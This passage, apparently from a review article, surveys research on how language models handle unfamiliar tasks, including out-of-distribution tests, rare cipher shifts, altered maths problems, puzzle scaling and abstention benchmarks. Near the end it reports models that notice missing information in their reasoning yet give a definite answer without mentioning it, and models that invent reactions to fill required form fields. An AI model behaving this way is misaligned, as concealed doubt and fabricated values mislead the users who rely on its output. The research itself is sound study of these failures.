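Further training with about 0.015% of new data was generally enough for the models to recover quickly from these failures. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it amounts to about 70 examples, far too few to supply the remaining answers, so the models must have learned something general from them. Zhao and colleagues regard this further training as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. For strings with unfamiliar arrangements of letters, recovery was more limited and depended on how closely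 the new examples resembled the test strings.

Two larger, pretrained models were also fine-tuned on the letter tasks. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B-Instruct got 0.01%. These results show that fine-tuning on a narrow format can leave even a large model unable to recombine what it has just learned. They are weaker evidence of what the same models could do if someone explained the two operations in plain English.

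### An error bound that cannot prove failure

Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their view that a chain of thought works only near the training distribution. Suppose that a loss between 0 and $B$ measures how wrong each response is. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

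Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test questions and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common.

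The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so it cannot prove that a model will fail. A model that had learned both operations perfectly would have zero loss on every combination, however large $\Delta$ was.

The bound also no longer restricts the loss once $\Delta$ reaches one half, because the middle term is then at least $B$ and the loss can never exceed $B$. In DataAlchemy, the examples of a held-out combination never occur in training, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is above $2B$. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss that is never negative, but removing it would still leave the bound too high to restrict the loss at $\Delta = 1$.

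More seriously, the proof does not work for a trained model. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent measurements is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality applies here only if the function is chosen before the sample is drawn, but training fits the function to the sample.

A simple counterexample is a program that memorises 10,000 training examples and answers every other question wrongly. Suppose the same question hardly ever comes up twice. The program's training loss is zero. If the test and training distributions are the same, $\Delta$ is also zero, and for $\delta = 0.01$ the theorem limits the test loss to 1.5% of the maximum, but the true figure is nearly 100%. A valid bound would use the loss on fresh examples, or add a term for the range of functions that training could have produced.

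Another of their theorems states that success falls exponentially as the number of new parts in a task grows. The proof assumes that each new part multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. This is almost the same as assuming the conclusion, so the case for brittleness depends on the experiments.

### Learning a function from examples in the prompt

Language models can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studied this with numbers instead of text. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of one hidden function, and a model with 9.5 million weights had to predict the next output.

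In one experiment, half of the training functions used all 20 input numbers and half used only two of them. A model trained on this mixture did almost as well on each type as a model trained only on that type, so it could identify the type from the examples.

A model trained on straight lines and cosine waves predicted either one well, but did much worse with functions outside that mixture. Its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave in which both contributed substantially. They also failed for waves of extremely low or high frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

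The model could have learned well and still failed in these cases. Every function in its training was either a line or a wave, so a predictor that made perfect use of this fact would give a sum of the two no probability and would also fail on sums.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, examined how varied the training tasks must be before a model goes beyond them. Each task was a linear function

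$$y = w \cdot x$$

with ten input numbers $x$ and ten coefficients $w$. The coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed pole, and then tested them everywhere on the sphere, with 50 examples in each prompt.

Models trained on tasks up to at least about 120° from the pole did well on the whole sphere, including tasks almost directly opposite the pole. Below that threshold, models did well only in the training region, although performance outside it improved somewhat from 45° upwards. Adding random noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. The threshold stayed near 120° for models with two, three or ten layers.

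In ten dimensions, a 120° region covers about 94% of the sphere. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where such a region covers only 75%, so the region does not need to cover nearly the whole sphere.

Goddard and colleagues trained a further 480 models, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and did badly on any others. Those trained on many tasks from a small region did well on new tasks only within that region. Models did well everywhere if their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

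The models that generalised did so by departing from the ideal solution for their training data. An ideal predictor for that data would assign zero probability to tasks outside the training region, and so would do badly on the opposite side of the sphere. Within their training region, however, specialised models were more accurate than ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, when the prompt contained only a few examples.

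The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of novelty. Goddard and colleagues changed the coefficients but kept every function linear, so fitting a linear function solves every task on the sphere. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested sums of lines and waves, a form of function that never occurred in training, and a method learned from separate lines and waves would not necessarily fit them.

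### Chess positions removed from training

Chess has more complicated rules and an exact way to check whether a model follows them. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million weights on about 528 million positions from online games, each paired with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The model never received the rules, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal move.

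Before training, about 2.5 million chess positions were removed from the data. These positions can arise only after a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The model was then tested on such positions and on even less familiar ones.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
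|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model followed the rules far more reliably than it found the best move. All its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing the king. Such a piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, and the model made an illegal move in four of them. The figures for the best move are harder to compare between puzzles and openings, since a puzzle usually has only one good move while an opening position has several.

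Whole games gave a similar result. On Lichess, a chess website, the model's rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. But against weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish, it did clearly worse in Chess960 than in standard chess. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all, the model's moves were legal 96% of the time, but its Lichess rating was only 1178, better than 8.4% of players.

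This difference makes sense if the model learned a separate rule for how each piece moves. A third queen moves like the first, and the training data contained queens on every part of the board. But a good plan depends on the whole position and the aim of the game, both of which are new to the model in Horde.

### Longer chains of reasoning

Models can also learn to take more steps than any training example required. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. In the paper's task, the model receives a starting point and the jumbled links of two separate chains. It must name the last point of the chain containing the starting point, and it may write other points first. An efficient method is to follow the links one at a time.

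A proof shows that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to this method if the model already has a slight tendency to follow links forwards and enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then also solves examples that start further from the end than any in training. But if every training example starts far from the end, the model hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

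Early in training, the model often jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of avoiding such a jump. Then about 51% of three-step attempts avoid one, but only about 1% of 20-step attempts do. The reward for a long example is therefore nearly random, and the model can learn almost nothing from it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic problems whose variables depend on one another. They further trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Its accuracy was 52.9% after training only on difficulty 15 and 96.2% after training on difficulties 1 to 15. It still reached 91.6% after training on difficulties 1 to 10, although the test problems were harder than any in this further training.

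That model's original training data might have included something similar, but the researchers repeated the experiment with a model pretrained only on easier problems of the same kind. This model reached 43.2% at difficulty 20 after training on that difficulty alone, and 78.7% after training on difficulties 1 to 17. Training on very easy problems alone was not enough in these experiments, although the theorem would allow it for chains.

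The design of the network can matter as much as the data. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing any steps. One of their examples is the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A transformer passes its input through a series of layers, and typically identifies John Lennon in the early layers and Yoko Ono in the later ones. If only the early layers store the fact that Lennon married Ono, the model cannot use it in the later layers, where it is needed.

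A recurrent-depth transformer runs the same layers several times, so the same stored facts are available at every stage. Kohli and colleagues trained recurrent-depth and ordinary transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. They kept 5% of the facts out of the combined training questions, then tested the models on questions that combined two of those facts. An ordinary transformer failed completely, even with eight layers. Models that ran four layers two or more times learned to answer the test questions, but only long after they had memorised the training data.

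Repeating a model's layers also helped with longer chains of facts. Kohli and colleagues trained models on questions that combined up to 12 facts, and the best could answer questions that combined up to 19, but only if they repeated their layers more often in the test than in training. Too many repetitions made the answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking.

### What separates success from failure

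How a model handles a new combination depends heavily on whether a shortcut would work just as well on the training data. In DataAlchemy's test of new combinations, the training tasks were rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, so a rotation always followed an initial shift. A model could ignore the second label whenever the first was a shift and still get every training example right. If asked to shift twice, such a model would shift correctly and then rotate, which fits the results. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

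In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) used six operations instead of two. Each operation replaced letters according to its own random table. Small models trained to write the intermediate results were almost perfectly accurate on unseen sequences of two to six operations. There are 36 possible sequences of two operations, and the researchers trained on 80% of them. Each operation was followed by about five different ones in training, so a model had to read the second label to answer correctly.

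Accuracy fell as the training data became less balanced, so that the test put operations in positions where they had been rare or absent in training. It also fell when the number of operations in a sequence differed greatly from the number in training. Writing out the steps therefore doesn't guarantee success, but these models did much better than Zhao and colleagues' results alone would suggest.

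Models trained to give only the final answer got none of the unseen sequences of operations right. On another set of operations, such as sorting letters or extracting the vowels, similar models sometimes appeared to succeed. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to unseen sequences that had the same effect as ones in the training data. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. Accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence, and about 80% when all of them did.

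In the successful cases, the training data contained each part in enough different settings to make a general rule more useful than a shortcut. The models could also apply that rule repeatedly, either by writing out steps or by running the same layers again. In reinforcement learning, some examples were easy enough for the model to succeed early and learn from it. The absence of these conditions explains many of the failures better than distance from the training data alone. Even in chess positions with three queens, which had zero probability in training, the model's moves were nearly always legal.

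Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, argues that a pure transformer cannot learn from finite data to evaluate nested expressions, such as "either both true and false or true", at every possible depth. The argument depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about computational complexity. It also uses a theorem by Kraus and colleagues on the limits of what models with a fixed vocabulary can learn to do at all lengths, even if they write out their steps.

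This is consistent with the positive results. Going from 12 facts to 19 is very different from having no limit. In the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the vocabulary grows with chain length, so the theorem about a fixed vocabulary does not apply. Wei's conclusion is about a perfect general ability, and a model without it could still answer every question people actually ask.

### No way to abstain

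These experiments offer little evidence about whether models recognise unfamiliar questions, because almost none of the models had a way to signal that a question was unfamiliar. The models in DataAlchemy could produce only letters and operation labels. The models trained by Yadlowsky and colleagues and by Goddard and colleagues produced numbers, and the chess model of Mészáros and colleagues always chose a move. In the chain task, the model kept writing until it reached one of the two end points. The Qwen model could have written "I don't know", but its training did not reward that answer. A wrong answer in these tests therefore does not show that the model would still have answered if it had been able to abstain.

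Kohli and colleagues did measure something closer to recognition. As questions combined more facts, the model's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best wrong answer by a smaller margin. Calculating this margin requires knowing the correct answer. They also measured how widely the model spread its probability over all possible answers, which can be calculated without knowing the correct one, and used this to decide when the model should stop repeating its layers. The same measure could also have been used to decide when the model should give no answer, but they did not test that.

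Adding "I don't know" to the possible outputs would not have been enough, because it was never the correct answer in training. A model would have produced a string of letters even for an operation whose label it had never seen.

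## Familiar tasks made rare or altered

Nobody outside the developer can remove examples from a finished commercial model's training data, so researchers can instead compare the model's accuracy on two versions of a task that need the same reasoning, one common on the web and one rare. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both. A gap suggests that part of its skill depends on the common version. The rare versions are mostly low-probability queries.

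The best-known results come from models of 2023 to 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Ciphers with common and rare shifts

A shift cipher works like the rotation in DataAlchemy, except that the letters can move any fixed number of places, not only 13. To decode a message, one numbers the letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z and calculates

$$p = (c - s) \bmod 26$$

where $c$ is the coded letter, $s$ is the shift and $p$ is the original letter. "Mod 26" here means adding 26 if the result is negative. Take the coded word "Iqxx" and a shift of 12. I is 8, and 8 − 12 + 26 is 22, which is W. Then q is 16, which gives 4, or e, and x is 23, which gives 11, or l. The word is "Well". With a shift of 13 the same word becomes "Jryy", and only the number to subtract changes.

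In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The prompt named the shift and included a decoded example. Three shifts are common on the web: 1 and 3 appear in explanations of ciphers, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with every other shift. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

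A shift of 2 is a shift of 1 applied twice. GPT-4 could usually do a shift of 1, but its accuracy on a shift of 2 was 2%. One possible reason is that the text after the first shift would be gibberish, and the same experiments found that GPT-4 was bad at producing improbable text.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4 in 2023:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
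|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculate with a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" | 39% | An invented version that adds "-uv" | 13% |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a common calculation. GPT-4 did better on it when the prompt mentioned temperatures, even though the instructions already gave the whole formula.

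In C4, a large collection of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order for numbers come up about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order was not hard in itself.

### The pull of a likely answer

GPT-4 also did worse when the task stayed the same but the correct answer was a less probable sentence. When sentences were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places, it decoded 51% of ordinary ones but 13% of improbable ones. When it reversed the order of a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

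McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. One of the test sentences asked whether people were building "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own". Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" by 10 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in this sentence. Together, the two factors favour "own" by 100 to 1. A model that had mastered the cipher might favour "owl" by a million to one on the letters alone, and would then decode the word correctly.

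This also explains what GPT-4 wrote when it could hardly use the coded text. Its answers for a shift of 10 included "To be or not to be" and a version of the quick brown fox sentence, which are very common strings of words but have almost nothing to do with the input.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran some of the same tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%.

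Scores that high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. On ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but better with 13 when the answer was less probable.

Accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was. In the cipher task, it ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The model also wrote more hidden reasoning for improbable answers, and for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks. Training on reasoning therefore made the model much better at rare tasks but did not remove its sensitivity to probability.

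### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed an assumption behind a task instead of looking for a rare version of it, and called the results counterfactual tasks. One was addition in other number bases. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 34 and 28, one adds 4 and 8 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, so the answer is 63, compared with 62 in base 10.

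The researchers told GPT-4 to reason step by step, and gave it either no worked examples or 16 of them. It added two-digit numbers with the following accuracy:

| Base | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding the instructions explains little of the gap between GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 and in base 9. When asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. The gap was wider for longer numbers. With four digits and no examples, its accuracy was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

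The worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 by about 50 percentage points, even though they supplied none of the answers. GPT-4 evidently had much of the necessary skill but often failed to apply it without help.

The size of the gap varied across the other ten tasks. GPT-4 predicted a program's output correctly 73.5% of the time in Python, but only 24.8% of the time in an imaginary language that differed only in numbering list items from 1 instead of 0. It judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy, which fell to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% with ordinary premises to 82.7% with premises that contradict common sense.

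Wu and colleagues conclude that language models both reason and recite. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually also did better on the altered ones, which would be unexpected if the ordinary scores reflected memory alone.

### School problems with new numbers and idle details

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that developers have long used to test models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In another set, GSM-NoOp, they added a detail that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

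In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (2024) | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
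| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is weak evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse, but o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Their significance test also treated the score on the originals as exact, although with only 100 questions, chance alone would move a score of 87% by about three points either way. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued for a test that allows for this, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not significant under that test. Where a drop is real, one explanation is that the original problems were in the training data.

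The irrelevant detail had a far larger effect. Extra length does not explain it, because o1-preview still scored 94.0% when the researchers instead added two clauses that did affect the answer. They argue that school problems in the training data seldom contain unnecessary information, so models used every number in their calculations. For example, o1-preview took 10% off a shopping bill because prices had been 10% lower the year before, and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

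Some of the added details are less clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader might reasonably think the donation affects the answer, so a few of the errors may be due to an odd question, though that explanation hardly fits the kiwi problem.

### Longer puzzles and *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. A larger puzzle is rarer in text but also needs more steps, so unlike the cipher tests, this test does not isolate the effect of rarity.

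The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, with similar models that answered directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were still well below their output limit. The paper presents this as a fundamental limit on their reasoning.

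Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, found that the test included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The test still marked every model as having failed. A model could have responded well by pointing out that the puzzle was impossible, although Lawsen gives no example of one doing so.

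Lawsen also argues that limits on answer length made models look worse than they were. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that most of the models could write. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, where a solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models ended their answers before reaching the limit. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

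Early stopping cannot explain all the failures, since Shojaee and colleagues found that failed attempts often settled on a wrong answer early and stuck to it. A small error rate that stays the same at every move could account for many such failures, because it makes accuracy collapse as puzzles get larger. If each move independently has a 99% chance of being right, a model completes 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones.

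When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Their success is weak evidence of reasoning about something new, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But it is consistent with another result from Shojaee and colleagues, who found that models did no better when the prompt included the method. The models of early 2025 could state the procedure but could not reliably carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves. The criticism does not undermine that finding, though it does invalidate the scores for six or more pairs in the river-crossing puzzle. The remaining results do not support the broader conclusion about a fundamental limit.

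### How large the gap is now

The o1-preview results are more than two years old and do not show how large the gap between common and rare versions of a task is in 2026 models. Two papers from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models. Together they were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. In 2023, GPT-4 often miscounted letters, and it did better when the correct number was a common one, such as 30, than when it was 29. The newer test does not compare common numbers with rare ones, but accuracy close to 100% leaves little room for a gap.

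*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) added irrelevant variables to physics questions for Qwen2.5-7B. In 12 of 35 groups of questions, this cut the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer by at least 39%. The correct answer could still be the most likely one after a drop of that size, such as from 95% to 58%. Because the model is small and dates from 2024, the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

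The misspelled exam of Suresh and colleagues is closer in design to the older studies, and GPT-5-thinking-nano lost about five percentage points on it. Together, these results suggest that the large gaps of 2023 have shrunk wherever a model can write out its reasoning. They don't show that the gaps have closed on hard tasks, where o1-preview still had them.

### Rare, or simply harder?

A rare version of a task may be harder for reasons other than its rarity. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and that base 11 needs an extra symbol. But GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though sums in base 8 have more digits still. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are more common in text.

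Shift ciphers separate the two factors better, which is why Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose them for *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. A larger shift takes more counting, but frequency does not rise or fall steadily with the size of the shift. GPT-4 did far worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 13, the opposite of what would happen if counting were the main difficulty.

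Tokens are another complication because coded text breaks into different tokens under different shifts, and the second letter of a word usually sits inside a token, where a model cannot read it directly. McCoy and colleagues controlled for tokens. In the acronym task, for instance, they used only seven-letter words made of two tokens. This makes the words comparable with one another, but second letters may still be harder to extract than first letters.

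The frequencies are estimates too, because OpenAI has not published its training data. In C4 a shift of 13 is by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

People might also do worse on the rare versions. Neither McCoy and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested people on the same questions, so their comparisons with humans are conjectures. Both groups expect people to handle unfamiliar versions better than models do, at least if they have enough time. McCoy and colleagues expect people to make some of the same mistakes, such as reading "own" for "owl", because earlier experiments found that readers often correct an implausible sentence without noticing.

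### Whether errors came with any sign of doubt

Most of these tests recorded only whether an answer was right. McCoy and colleagues also made a small check on whether GPT-4 would rate the questions it got wrong as difficult. They collected 15 wrong answers, five each from counting letters, moving words around in an improbable sentence, and decoding a shift of 10. After each one, they asked GPT-4 how difficult the question had been on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated all 15 at 1, the easiest, so the ratings would not have warned a user about the errors. A difficulty rating is not quite a statement of confidence, and 15 cases from 2023 don't show how later models would respond.

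The length of a model's reasoning is an unreliable warning sign, although o1-preview did write more when the answer was improbable. *The Illusion of Thinking* found that reasoning grew longer as puzzles became harder, then shorter as accuracy collapsed, so a short chain of thought could accompany either a very easy puzzle or one the model had no chance of solving.

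## Tests with questions that have no answer

Most of the tests described so far use questions with a right answer, so "I don't know" either counts as a failure or is not a possible output. Other tests include questions that a model should decline to answer. In 2018 Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added such questions to SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. One passage in the new version, SQuAD 2.0, describes events that a university holds in January and May, and the question is what it holds every February.

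SelfAware, which Zhangyue Yin and colleagues released in 2023, contains questions without an accompanying passage. Its unanswerable questions call for speculation or opinion, or concern matters on which scientists disagree. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) points out that they also differ from the answerable ones in genre and vocabulary, so a model could separate the two groups by style alone. The paper therefore also used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. When five small open models were asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, their answers made a question with a false premise look more suspicious than a sound one 64–67% of the time for four models and 43% for the fifth. Guessing would give 50%.

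### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to cover many kinds of unanswerable question. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, 16 on general subjects and 4 on mathematics and science. For three of those four, the researchers took ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final question. They left out SelfAware because its questions are not labeled by type.

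They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The results by type for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, show how much this varies:

| Type of question | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
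| Outdated knowledge | What is the current audience score of a television series? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Missing context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |

In reply to the question about Orwell, another small model, OLMo 7B, wrote that he began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939, although Mark Twain had published it in 1876.

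Recall alone is not enough to evaluate abstention, because a model that never answered anything would have perfect recall. In a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts used in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), 44.7% are unanswerable, so more than half of such a model's abstentions would be unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for unnecessary abstentions and found that most models rarely made them.

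Larger models were hardly better. Average recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had the best average at 71%, and GPT-4o reached 69%.

Training on reasoning made abstention worse in both of the pairs that allow a direct comparison:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
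| s1.1 32B, the same model trained to reason | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, the same model trained to reason | 81% | 46% |

Recall dropped by an average of 24 percentage points. It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond these two models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to that of the ordinary models, but it had no version without reasoning for comparison. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open series whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered its recall by only one or two points.

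Letting a model reason for longer did not help either. When s1.1 could use up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly but abstained no more often, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. Changing o1's level of reasoning effort gave mixed results.

### Doubt in the reasoning, a definite answer at the end

One of the altered exam problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. If the top is at height $y$ and the foot is at distance $x$ from the wall, then $x^2 + y^2$ equals the squared length of the ladder, which never changes. It follows that

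$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\frac{x}{y}\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

Finding the speed of the ladder's top requires the ladder's length, which gives $x$, and the speed of its foot. The deleted text contained both. Only the question and four possible answers remained, and none of the answers was "cannot be determined".

In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing, and also wrote that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried 5 metres, because textbook problems often use that length, and later $3\sqrt{2}$ and 6 metres. It also tried working backwards from the answer choices and wrote that it was going in circles. Its final answer was $6\sqrt{2}$ metres per second, option B, and did not mention the missing length.

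The pattern was common enough to affect the scores. When Kirichenko and colleagues had the reasoning graded along with the answer, they counted more expressions of doubt, but some of the extra ones were about questions that did have an answer.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model in this position answers a different question from the user's. The ladder problem fits this proposal, since s1.1 kept replacing it with one about a ladder of known length. The test may have contributed, because its software stopped the reasoning at a fixed limit and added the words "Final Answer:", after which a model is less likely to admit ignorance than to choose from the list. Even so, the transcript is evidence that a model can detect a gap and still not mention it in its answer.

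### Forms that demand a value

Many businesses use language models to fill in forms for other software to read. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what happens when a form has a field for information that the input does not contain. He wrote 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, then asked 13 models how people were reacting. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, or in a form that required a value in every field. The required values included an overall sentiment, several themes and a representative quotation.

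| Model | Made up a reaction in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

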